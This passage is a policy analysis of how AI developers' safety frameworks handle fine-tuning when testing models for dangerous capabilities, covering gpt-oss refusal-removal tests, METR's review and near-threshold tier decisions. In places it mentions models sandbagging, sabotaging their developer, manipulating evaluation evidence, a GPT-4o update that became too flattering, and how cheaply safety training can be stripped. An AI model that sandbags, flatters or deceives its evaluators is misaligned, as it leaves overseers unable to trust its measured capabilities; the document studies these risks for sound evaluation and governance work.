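The fixed budget did not guarantee good elicitation. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. These techniques take far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps systematically. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because staff were still improving the elicitation, so it extended the interval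 between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing them.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed both numbers. Anthropic would instead match the expected efforts of potential adversaries in its tests and estimate informally how further scaling and research might improve results. It explained that new research can make a specific method outdated, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It would now make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

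This version of the policy nevertheless required some fine-tuning, and the wording was still there in version 2.2 of May 2025. Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the weights or get around safeguards, so it would test models without the training that makes them refuse. Every full assessment had to include at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Anthropic also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, expert prompting and fine-tuning, including training on the dangerous task itself, but it did not have to do that task-specific training.

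Version 2 also handled the problem of one-time testing better than OpenAI's framework does. It required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. Better fine-tuning methods could therefore lead to another test even if the underlying model had hardly changed.

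Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework in version 3.0, of February 2026. The main text of version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, mentions neither fine-tuning nor elicitation. For each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and gives capability evaluations as an example of how to do this.

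In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy itself gives two further reasons. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and it feared that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

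The second reason, about pauses and safeguards, does little to explain why the minimum for fine-tuning disappeared, because a developer can fine-tune a test copy regardless of what its competitors do. The argument that rules are too rigid is more relevant, since a rule that names today's best method may soon require the wrong one. But the minimum in version 2.2 described a result that testers would still want after methods changed: a model that follows instructions, uses tools and rarely refuses.

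### What a strong argument would have to cover

In one respect, version 3.4 could call for more fine-tuning than version 2.2 did. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends making a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the company's products or by stealing weights. The recommendation explicitly mentions modified weights. The attackers it describes are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A developer arguing that its model was too weak to help such a team would have to consider what the team could train the model to do.

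The developer could also argue that its safeguards and security are good enough even if the model is dangerous. The result of a capability test then matters less. Anthropic partly does this for known chemical and biological weapons. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3, so a low score on a poor test doesn't remove them. Under-elicitation can still do harm at the next threshold up, where the company has to decide whether those protections are enough.

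For a model that might sabotage its own developer, Anthropic writes that the argument for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning that the model cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Good elicitation is then essential, because the argument fails if the model is more capable than it appeared. For the most advanced systems, Anthropic calls for very high standards of evidence and a careful look at whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. It leaves open whether fine-tuning should be part of that work.

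Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Testers could help assess the first threshold by training a copy of a model on research tasks. A fine-tuning test does not suit the second, because the company has to look at its actual rate of progress across several generations of models.

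The main criticism of this approach is that it lets Anthropic decide how much effort to put into testing. Under version 2.2, an employee or outside reviewer could ask a yes-or-no question about whether testers had done the basic fine-tuning. Under version 3.4, the reviewer has to judge the strength of the whole argument, and a company under commercial pressure may be easier to convince than its critics. Anthropic acknowledges that actors may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, ideally backed by regulation, decide which arguments are adequate.

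For now, outside checks only partly fill the gap. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' evaluations, the results and its reasoning. External reviewers, who must have experience of how evaluations can mislead, comment on whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. But Anthropic requires a full review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A separate review checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but version 3.4 contains no elicitation procedure to check.

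External review can still reveal a real disagreement. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Testing the company's argument from the public report alone would have been much harder.

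### Microsoft, G42, Google DeepMind and Meta

The frameworks that four other companies published or revised in 2025 vary widely in how much they cover fine-tuning. Later revisions may have changed their wording.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) is the most specific of the frameworks about training a model for the dangerous task. Microsoft first checks its most advanced models for leading indicators of high-risk capabilities, then assesses more deeply any model that shows them. The deeper assessment includes a concerted effort to elicit the capability, which can include fine-tuning the model to perform better on it, or choosing prompts, scaffolds and tools for the same purpose. Microsoft also expects its testers to extrapolate from their own resources to those available to the attackers in each threat model.

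This arrangement is close to a trigger based on an early warning score, because the result of a less intensive test leads to more intensive elicitation. But Microsoft presents fine-tuning and better prompting as alternatives, so its testers could complete the deeper assessment without fine-tuning the model. Like the Code's lighter-touch evaluations, the first test can also fail to give a warning if the model refuses or sandbags.

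G42's framework, also from February 2025, lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering and tool use as ways to improve performance, overcome refusals and avoid underestimating a model. Like the Code, it gives fine-tuning as an example and sets no particular condition for its use.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to equip models with suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations", so that its tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. The phrase could include fine-tuning but does not name it. The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An alert could be a natural time to start fine-tuning, but the framework does not link the two.

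Meta's omission of fine-tuning is more surprising because the company was publishing the weights of its leading models when it released its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework commits Meta to preparing models for testing in a way that accounts for the tools and scaffolding a threat actor might use, but that passage doesn't mention fine-tuning. Meta also committed to assessing risk under the planned method of release, and a careful evaluator could infer the need for fine-tuning from that. OpenAI's framework states this inference explicitly.

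| Framework | Is fine-tuning named? | Required, conditional or an example? | What switches it on? | Effort specified | Must the company report its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Yes | Conditional, given as an example | Planned release of weights | High end of expected attackers' elicitation; no budget | Only as part of the scope of testing |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced) | Yes | Basic fine-tuning required; possible gain from more to be considered | A full assessment; attackers' resources | Match realistic attackers | No specific rule |
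| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No | Neither; depends on the safety argument | Nothing stated | "Significant effort" | Evaluations and results, but no rule on methods |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes | One of several methods | Deeper assessment after leading indicators | Extrapolate to attackers' resources | No specific rule |
| G42, February 2025 | Yes | Example | Nothing specific | No amount | No specific rule |
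| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No; "other augmentations" | Neither | Nothing specific | No amount | No specific rule |
| Meta, February 2025 | No; tools and scaffolding | Neither | Nothing specific | Account for what a threat actor might use | No specific rule |

### Wording that a regulator could copy

OpenAI's link between the type of access to a model and the test method would need the least rewriting to become regulation. A regulator could replace "should" with "must" and list the kinds of access that call for fine-tuning, starting with published weights and then fine-tuning services for customers. The list could also include theft of the weights where the developer's security is not designed to stop the attackers in its own risk scenarios. OpenAI's list of deployment changes would help a regulator set the timing of tests, since a company may publish a model's weights long after it tested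 the closed version.

For closed models, the minimum in Anthropic's version 2.2 is the most practical text to copy. Basic fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less costs little compared with training it to be good at biology, and an inspector can easily check whether a developer did it. Testing after this fine-tuning would catch a model that scores zero because it refuses, but would not show how much capability a determined attacker could add through specialised training. The minimum is therefore too weak as the only requirement for open-weight models.

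Effort is harder to put into a rule. Anthropic's old figure of 1% is simple to check, but it scales with the developer's budget rather than the attacker's. As a share of training cost, it would be $1 million for a $100 million model, similar to the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss. For a $10 billion model it would be $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could spend. Matching the effort to the attacker's, as in the OpenAI and Microsoft texts, avoids this problem but, like the Code, lets the developer choose a weak attacker. A regulator could prevent that by writing its own description of the attacker, much as Anthropic now does for novel weapons, and updating it as training gets cheaper.

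A regulator could start from Microsoft's two stages of testing when writing a rule about early warning scores. It would have to specify how close to a threshold a score must be to trigger the second stage, and require the first test to use a version of the model that does not refuse. It would also have to require fine-tuning in the second stage or state what evidence would justify leaving it out.

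The frameworks give much less guidance on how to fine-tune. They do not specify how closely the training tasks should resemble the test or how much effort a team should make before stopping. A company could train briefly on poorly chosen data, record no improvement and correctly report that it had fine-tuned the model. A rule requiring fine-tuning would therefore also need to cover the quality of the training.

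The lack of disclosure would be easier to fix. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to tell the public when it decides against fine-tuning, so a reader of a system card or Risk Report may not know whether the company skipped a test or ran it and left it out. A regulator could require one sentence saying whether the developer fine-tuned the model for each dangerous capability and, if not, a second explaining why.

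## Planned release of model weights and the tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss

With gpt-oss, OpenAI followed its framework's suggestion to fine-tune a model before publishing the weights. Outsiders can follow the decision unusually well, because OpenAI published a research paper and a model card, and METR published a review of the method. OpenAI released two versions on 5 August 2025, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It had delayed the launch in July for more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

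OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High tier in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

### The assumed attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, a seven-figure computing budget, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data. They assumed that this attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips to train the larger version, which would cost about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, close to the attacker's budget. Lack of data and expertise would therefore probably be a bigger obstacle to building such a model than the price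 of the chips.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which removed its refusals. It then trained one copy, with a web browser and specialist material, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another, with a command line, to be as capable as possible at hacking. It did not release either copy.

OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system, which is probably better than what most attackers have, but Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The hacking set included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with worse methods but better data might therefore have made the model more capable in some areas.

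### Biology scores

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. Two were ProtocolQA and the long-form questions about biological threats, on which gpt-oss gave such different results. The third, a multiple-choice test, covered practical know-how that scientists usually pick up from colleagues or in the laboratory. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, was new and used 52 procedures that scientists had written up from their own work. These procedures were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them.

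The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues report. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were the leading Chinese open-weight models at the time, and o3 was a closed OpenAI model.

| Model | Practical know-how | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, release version | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
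| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, as above plus biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 (consensus answer) | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

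On ProtocolQA, this work raised the score by less than two points over the release version. The tuned copy was 26 points short of the expert baseline and well below the median expert, who scored 42%. It also fell about 11 points short on TroubleshootingBench. These gaps are much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, which Wallace and colleagues estimate at several points on some tests.

The tuned copy was weaker than o3 on three of the four tests and about level with it on the fourth, which covered practical know-how. Wallace and colleagues put the copy one point ahead on that test, while o3 ranks first in the model card. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned copy did about as well as o3 on these and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also questioned the model by hand and gave it design tasks, and found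 it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The comparison with other open models is less reassuring. The tuned copy did no better than its rivals on the long-form questions, but even the release version beat all three by a statistically significant margin on TroubleshootingBench. Troubleshooting was also where models were furthest behind human experts. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology is fair for the tests on average, but weaker for troubleshooting, the skill that mattered most to the tier decision.

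### Cyber scores

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. OpenAI tested models on professional-level hacking puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned copy scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the untuned model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out complete attacks on five simulated networks, and no model succeeded on any of them without help.

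Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation. gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not help. In 74% of cases the tuned copy did not try to use its browser, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which the model had already been trained extensively to avoid.

Repeated attempts could still make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it could try each one 367 times. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker who privately searches public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

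### How OpenAI used the results

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after fine-tuning. An important part of the argument was that OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, so a fine-tuned model that was generally weaker than o3 should be below High too. This reasoning depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly.

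OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then included Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them during testing. Its finding that gpt-oss added little depended partly on these later models. With the same scores, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier.

The tests left several ways to make gpt-oss more dangerous unexplored:

- An attacker could spend more than OpenAI assumed, or use training methods that did not exist in 2025.
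- OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. An attacker could put such material back. A comparison with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction, suggested that this might not help much, but OpenAI did not try it.
- More elaborate scaffolds, specialised hacking software or a combination of several models might raise the scores.
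- Outsiders can modify weights without ordinary fine-tuning, for example by merging two models or deleting parts of one.

Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real task. OpenAI did not directly measure how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, though one that can't correct a laboratory protocol would probably not help much.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method before the release. METR (2025) published its own account that October. METR's task was to help determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss past OpenAI's thresholds. It did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

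OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. A proposal had to improve elicitation or add evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A long laboratory study with novices, for example, would probably not have qualified. METR reviewed a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned copy of o4-mini, then had an hour-long question session. The draft's results were also for o4-mini, so METR made its recommendations before seeing how gpt-oss performed.

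METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance, and retested all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added training material with deliberate errors in protocols |
| Show how scores change with more computing time during the test | Published plots |
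| State the attacker's computing power, expertise and access to data | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate failures caused by refusal from lack of ability | Reported scores for a copy trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for the High tier and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR focused on ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests. A model's tier could therefore depend heavily on this test. Without METR's recommendations, OpenAI might have run it on a copy of the model with less relevant training, and a low score would have been weaker evidence of low capability.

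METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight, probably because it considers the request for clear criteria only partly met. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional evaluations. According to the model card, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI turned down a request to apply a stronger scaffold to every test because it expected little further gain. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because no other test gave the same information.

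The missing criteria are the most serious gap. OpenAI told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes scores, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders know that gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped the release. The model was far from the High threshold if OpenAI requires a model to beat the experts on every test, but much closer if beating them on most tests is enough.

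METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded on the criteria for High, and OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for making the decision "without external oversight". That is right in the sense that no reviewer could delay or stop the release. But the reviewers did change the tests, and SecureBio itself examined a fine-tuned copy of the model.

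### Open-weight releases after gpt-oss

Other developers do not seem to have adopted OpenAI's approach. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues note that neither presented comparable tests.

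OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case tests for its next open-weight release, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. These models classify text according to a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss without extra biology or cybersecurity data, and judged that the earlier tests still applied. This seems reasonable, because anyone who wanted a dangerous version could already start from gpt-oss.

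Much larger models followed in 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.2 (June) and GLM-5.3 (August) from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and Kimi K3 (July) from Moonshot, also Chinese. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark in October, and Mistral released those of Large 4 at about the same time. Public evidence that anyone tested these models after fine-tuning them for biology or cyberattacks is hard to find, though the developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

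Mistral did publish a safety score for Large 4. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, the model refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, which Mistral says is the highest rate of any open model. Mistral also warned that the safeguards on its API do not automatically carry over when customers run the model themselves. A refusal rate helps predict how the model will respond to ordinary users, but it is poor evidence of what someone could get the model to do by retraining it. For example, gpt-oss refused the long-form biology questions, but scored 62.5% on them after OpenAI removed the refusals.

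Meta has taken a different precaution by keeping its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed and releasing the weaker Muse Spark Open. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta executive Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology openly, for reasons of security and performance. Holding back the stronger model limits the risk from Meta's own releases only if Muse Spark Open is weak enough, which still has to be tested. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Fine-tuning it would take considerably more equipment.

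These models are probably much closer to the High tier than gpt-oss was. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. OpenAI began treating one of its closed models as High in biology in July 2025 and later did the same for its GPT-5.6 models. Mozilla's estimate is based on general measures of ability, so it doesn't prove that any open model has reached High in biology, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a new one would fall 26 points short on ProtocolQA.

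### The case for making open release a trigger

A developer can correct a mistake in a closed model after release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering gpt-oss but could not remove the copies people already had. Only tests run before release can therefore affect whether the weights become public.

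A developer also cannot watch how people use weights they have downloaded. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found users working with Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer probably would not have known and would have had no accounts to ban.

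Outsiders can undo a model's safety training without OpenAI's resources. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release, according to Özcan and colleagues. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes, but Casper and colleagues write that in independent tests, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its resistance. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer, but the model can still answer questions about that material if someone gives it the right textbook or paper.

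For these reasons, testing a fine-tuned copy is more realistic. It also fits the Code's duty to match the capabilities of misuse actors. A regulator can easily verify a plan to publish weights, whereas people can argue at length about whether a score is close to a threshold or a model is sandbagging.

A bad result would leave a developer that plans to release weights with few options. The developer of a closed model at High can filter requests, monitor accounts and tighten security around the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can switch off any filter that comes with them. The developer would therefore have to keep the model closed, retrain it on different data or release it in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest starting with limited access, possibly including a fine-tuning service, to see what people do with the model before anyone can download it. Because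 the options are so limited, a false alarm could keep a useful and fairly safe model from the public, but this is also a reason to run the test before the developer announces a release date.

### Cost to small developers

Open weights have benefits that a costly test could reduce. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need them against attackers who use AI. For example, CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. For a developer that could not afford a required test, the requirement would have a similar effect to a prohibition.

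Many small companies could not afford a seven-figure training run, but that was the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined, and a useful test can cost far less. After OpenAI had removed gpt-oss's refusals and given it a browser, specialist biology training raised its scores on the four tests by between 0.3 and 4.6 points. A small developer could have skipped that training and reached the same conclusion about the model's tier.

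It would be risky to generalise from this, because gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning and had less left to gain. Mistral credits three more weeks of such training for improvements in Large 4's coding and defensive cyber skills over a preview version. A model that has had little of this training may improve much more if an attacker trains it further. Small developers are the most likely to release such a model, and they also have the greatest need for the cheap test, which is least reliable for them.

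Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. OpenAI had specialist biology data that few small companies could assemble, and sharing such data freely would be unwise. A government institute or a trusted evaluator could hold the data and do the fine-tuning for them. A regulator could also limit the requirement to the most capable models. It could exempt derivatives such as gpt-oss-safeguard if the parent model has passed and the new training adds nothing relevant. The EU's stricter duties already apply only to models with systemic risk, and publishing the weights does not exempt such a model.

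### Similar models already in public hands

If a developer finds that its model is dangerous after fine-tuning but no more dangerous than one anyone can already download, withholding it might do little for safety and would deprive honest users of it. OpenAI gave this marginal-risk argument more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

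The argument is sound if the two models really are equivalent, but that is difficult to show. OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that it had not fine-tuned and, in most cases, had not given browsing. This made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, so the comparison erred on the side of caution. A developer that compared its own model without fine-tuning to a competitor's best published scores would introduce the opposite bias. Marginal risk is a poor reason to skip fine-tuning, because a proper comparison requires fine-tuning both models.

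Small increases in capability also add up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on ProtocolQA than the best one before it, and each developer calls the difference marginal. Since gpt-oss scored 28%, the ninth release after it would pass the expert baseline of 54% without any developer having made a large jump. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss and concluded that the model was below High, so it did not need the marginal argument to justify releasing a model above that threshold.

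At the July 2026 meeting of the Code's signatories, the AI Office took the view that developers should use clauses based on the marginal-risk argument only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE. The German outlet Digital Magazin, reporting on the AI Office's account of the meeting, adds that such clauses would have to meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The AI Office was not talking about elicitation, but a developer that wanted to rely on such a clause for an open-weight model would have trouble meeting strict evidence requirements if it had fine-tuned neither its own model nor the competitor's.

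### How much effort is enough

A test for an open-weight release has no obvious stopping point. The developer could always try more data, a longer training run or another method, and attackers will have years to do the same. Casper and colleagues note that even ordinary fine-tuning attacks vary in their data, length, algorithm and how fast the model learns, and that trying every combination would cost too much. Researchers do not yet know which combinations a good test has to include. METR adds that a biotechnology start-up could do major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publish the improved weights, a case that OpenAI's budget did not cover.

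This is a good objection to asking developers to prove that no one could ever make a model dangerous, but it is less persuasive against a test in which the regulator has defined the attacker's budget and skills. The regulator could also require developers to show how the score changed during training, as Wallace and colleagues did for one of their biology tests. If the score levelled off well before the budget ran out, more of the same training is unlikely to matter. If it was still rising at the end, the developer has not found the most this attacker could achieve.

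Better methods will appear after the release, so the developer needs a safety margin. gpt-oss had a margin of 26 points on ProtocolQA and 11 on TroubleshootingBench, which left room for a fair amount of progress. A model with a three-point margin might cross the threshold within months, and by then its developer could do little except warn people and keep the next model closed.

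## Scores close to a threshold, from Claude Opus 4 to the models of 2026

A developer that keeps its weights private can correct a wrong tier decision later, so compulsory fine-tuning is harder to justify for a closed model. The case for requiring it is strongest when the model scores just below a threshold, because a small gain from training would change its tier. Anthropic faced this situation in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached it, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

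### The scores behind the Claude Opus 4 decision

The result that Anthropic found too close to the threshold came from a controlled trial. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for the first group, 63% for people using Opus 4, and 42% for people using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times that of the first group. Anthropic had decided in advance that a factor of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

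Opus 4 was on the safe side of both thresholds, but the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the group without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a factor of 2.86. With such small groups, and an uncertainty of 13 points on each average, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The other biology tests pointed in different directions:

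| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | As above | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
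| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |

Anthropic gave the model tools and time to reason, revised its prompts after studying failures, and used a helpful-only version where it had one. Anthropic does not mention training a copy on biology tasks. There are signs that the tests missed some of the model's ability. On the first virology task, the release version scored higher than the helpful-only version, so removing the safeguards did not produce the strongest model. The model also answered the laboratory questions without search or bioinformatics tools.

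Testing a fine-tuned version of Opus 4 would probably not have changed the decision on that model, which got the stricter protections anyway. Such a test would have been more informative for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed below the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. Anthropic had other evidence, including the trial and Deloitte's expert testing, but it ran the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

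### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because its previous models were already "on the cusp" of that tier, and several small improvements could together move a model into it.

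ChatGPT agent's scores were close to the expert baselines. On ProtocolQA, it scored higher than earlier OpenAI models but below the median expert's 42%. On practical know-how, it scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%). It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions chosen by SecureBio, while o3 averaged 1.5.

One of SecureBio's tests also shows how easily a score can come out too low. Partway through the test, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, without its usual searches and calculations. It then scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio had selected. Fixing this did not require fine-tuning, but a tier decision based on that score alone would have been badly wrong.

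OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High the following month, again without definitive evidence. It also ran its biology tests on a version that used more computing time in parallel. It said this was partly because the model was close to the High threshold. This is a useful precedent for a rule that applies when a model is near a threshold, although OpenAI responded with more computing time rather than fine-tuning.

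In its gpt-oss decision, OpenAI used o3 as the comparison only a month after describing its previous models as on the cusp of High. Because o3 was so close to the threshold, the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

### The next tier in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as past the threshold for known weapons, and the hard decision was whether they had also passed the threshold for novel ones, called CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing a new chemical or biological weapon. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

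Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again puts the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The model scored 81% and 87% on the two virology tasks, above the 80% that Anthropic considers notable. In a test of designing RNA sequences, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 people from the field. These automated results therefore gave little support for placing it below the tier. Anthropic relied on weaknesses that people found when they worked with the model: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also found that the decision depended mostly on these human-run exercises.

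Participants in the exercises generally used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the model it released, and writes that this modestly reduces its confidence. The earlier version also occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. So the evidence that kept Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier came partly from a copy that was worse than the released model, a problem that had also appeared on one Opus 4 test. Modest fine-tuning to make a better helpful-only copy would be directly relevant here, even without any training in weapons development.

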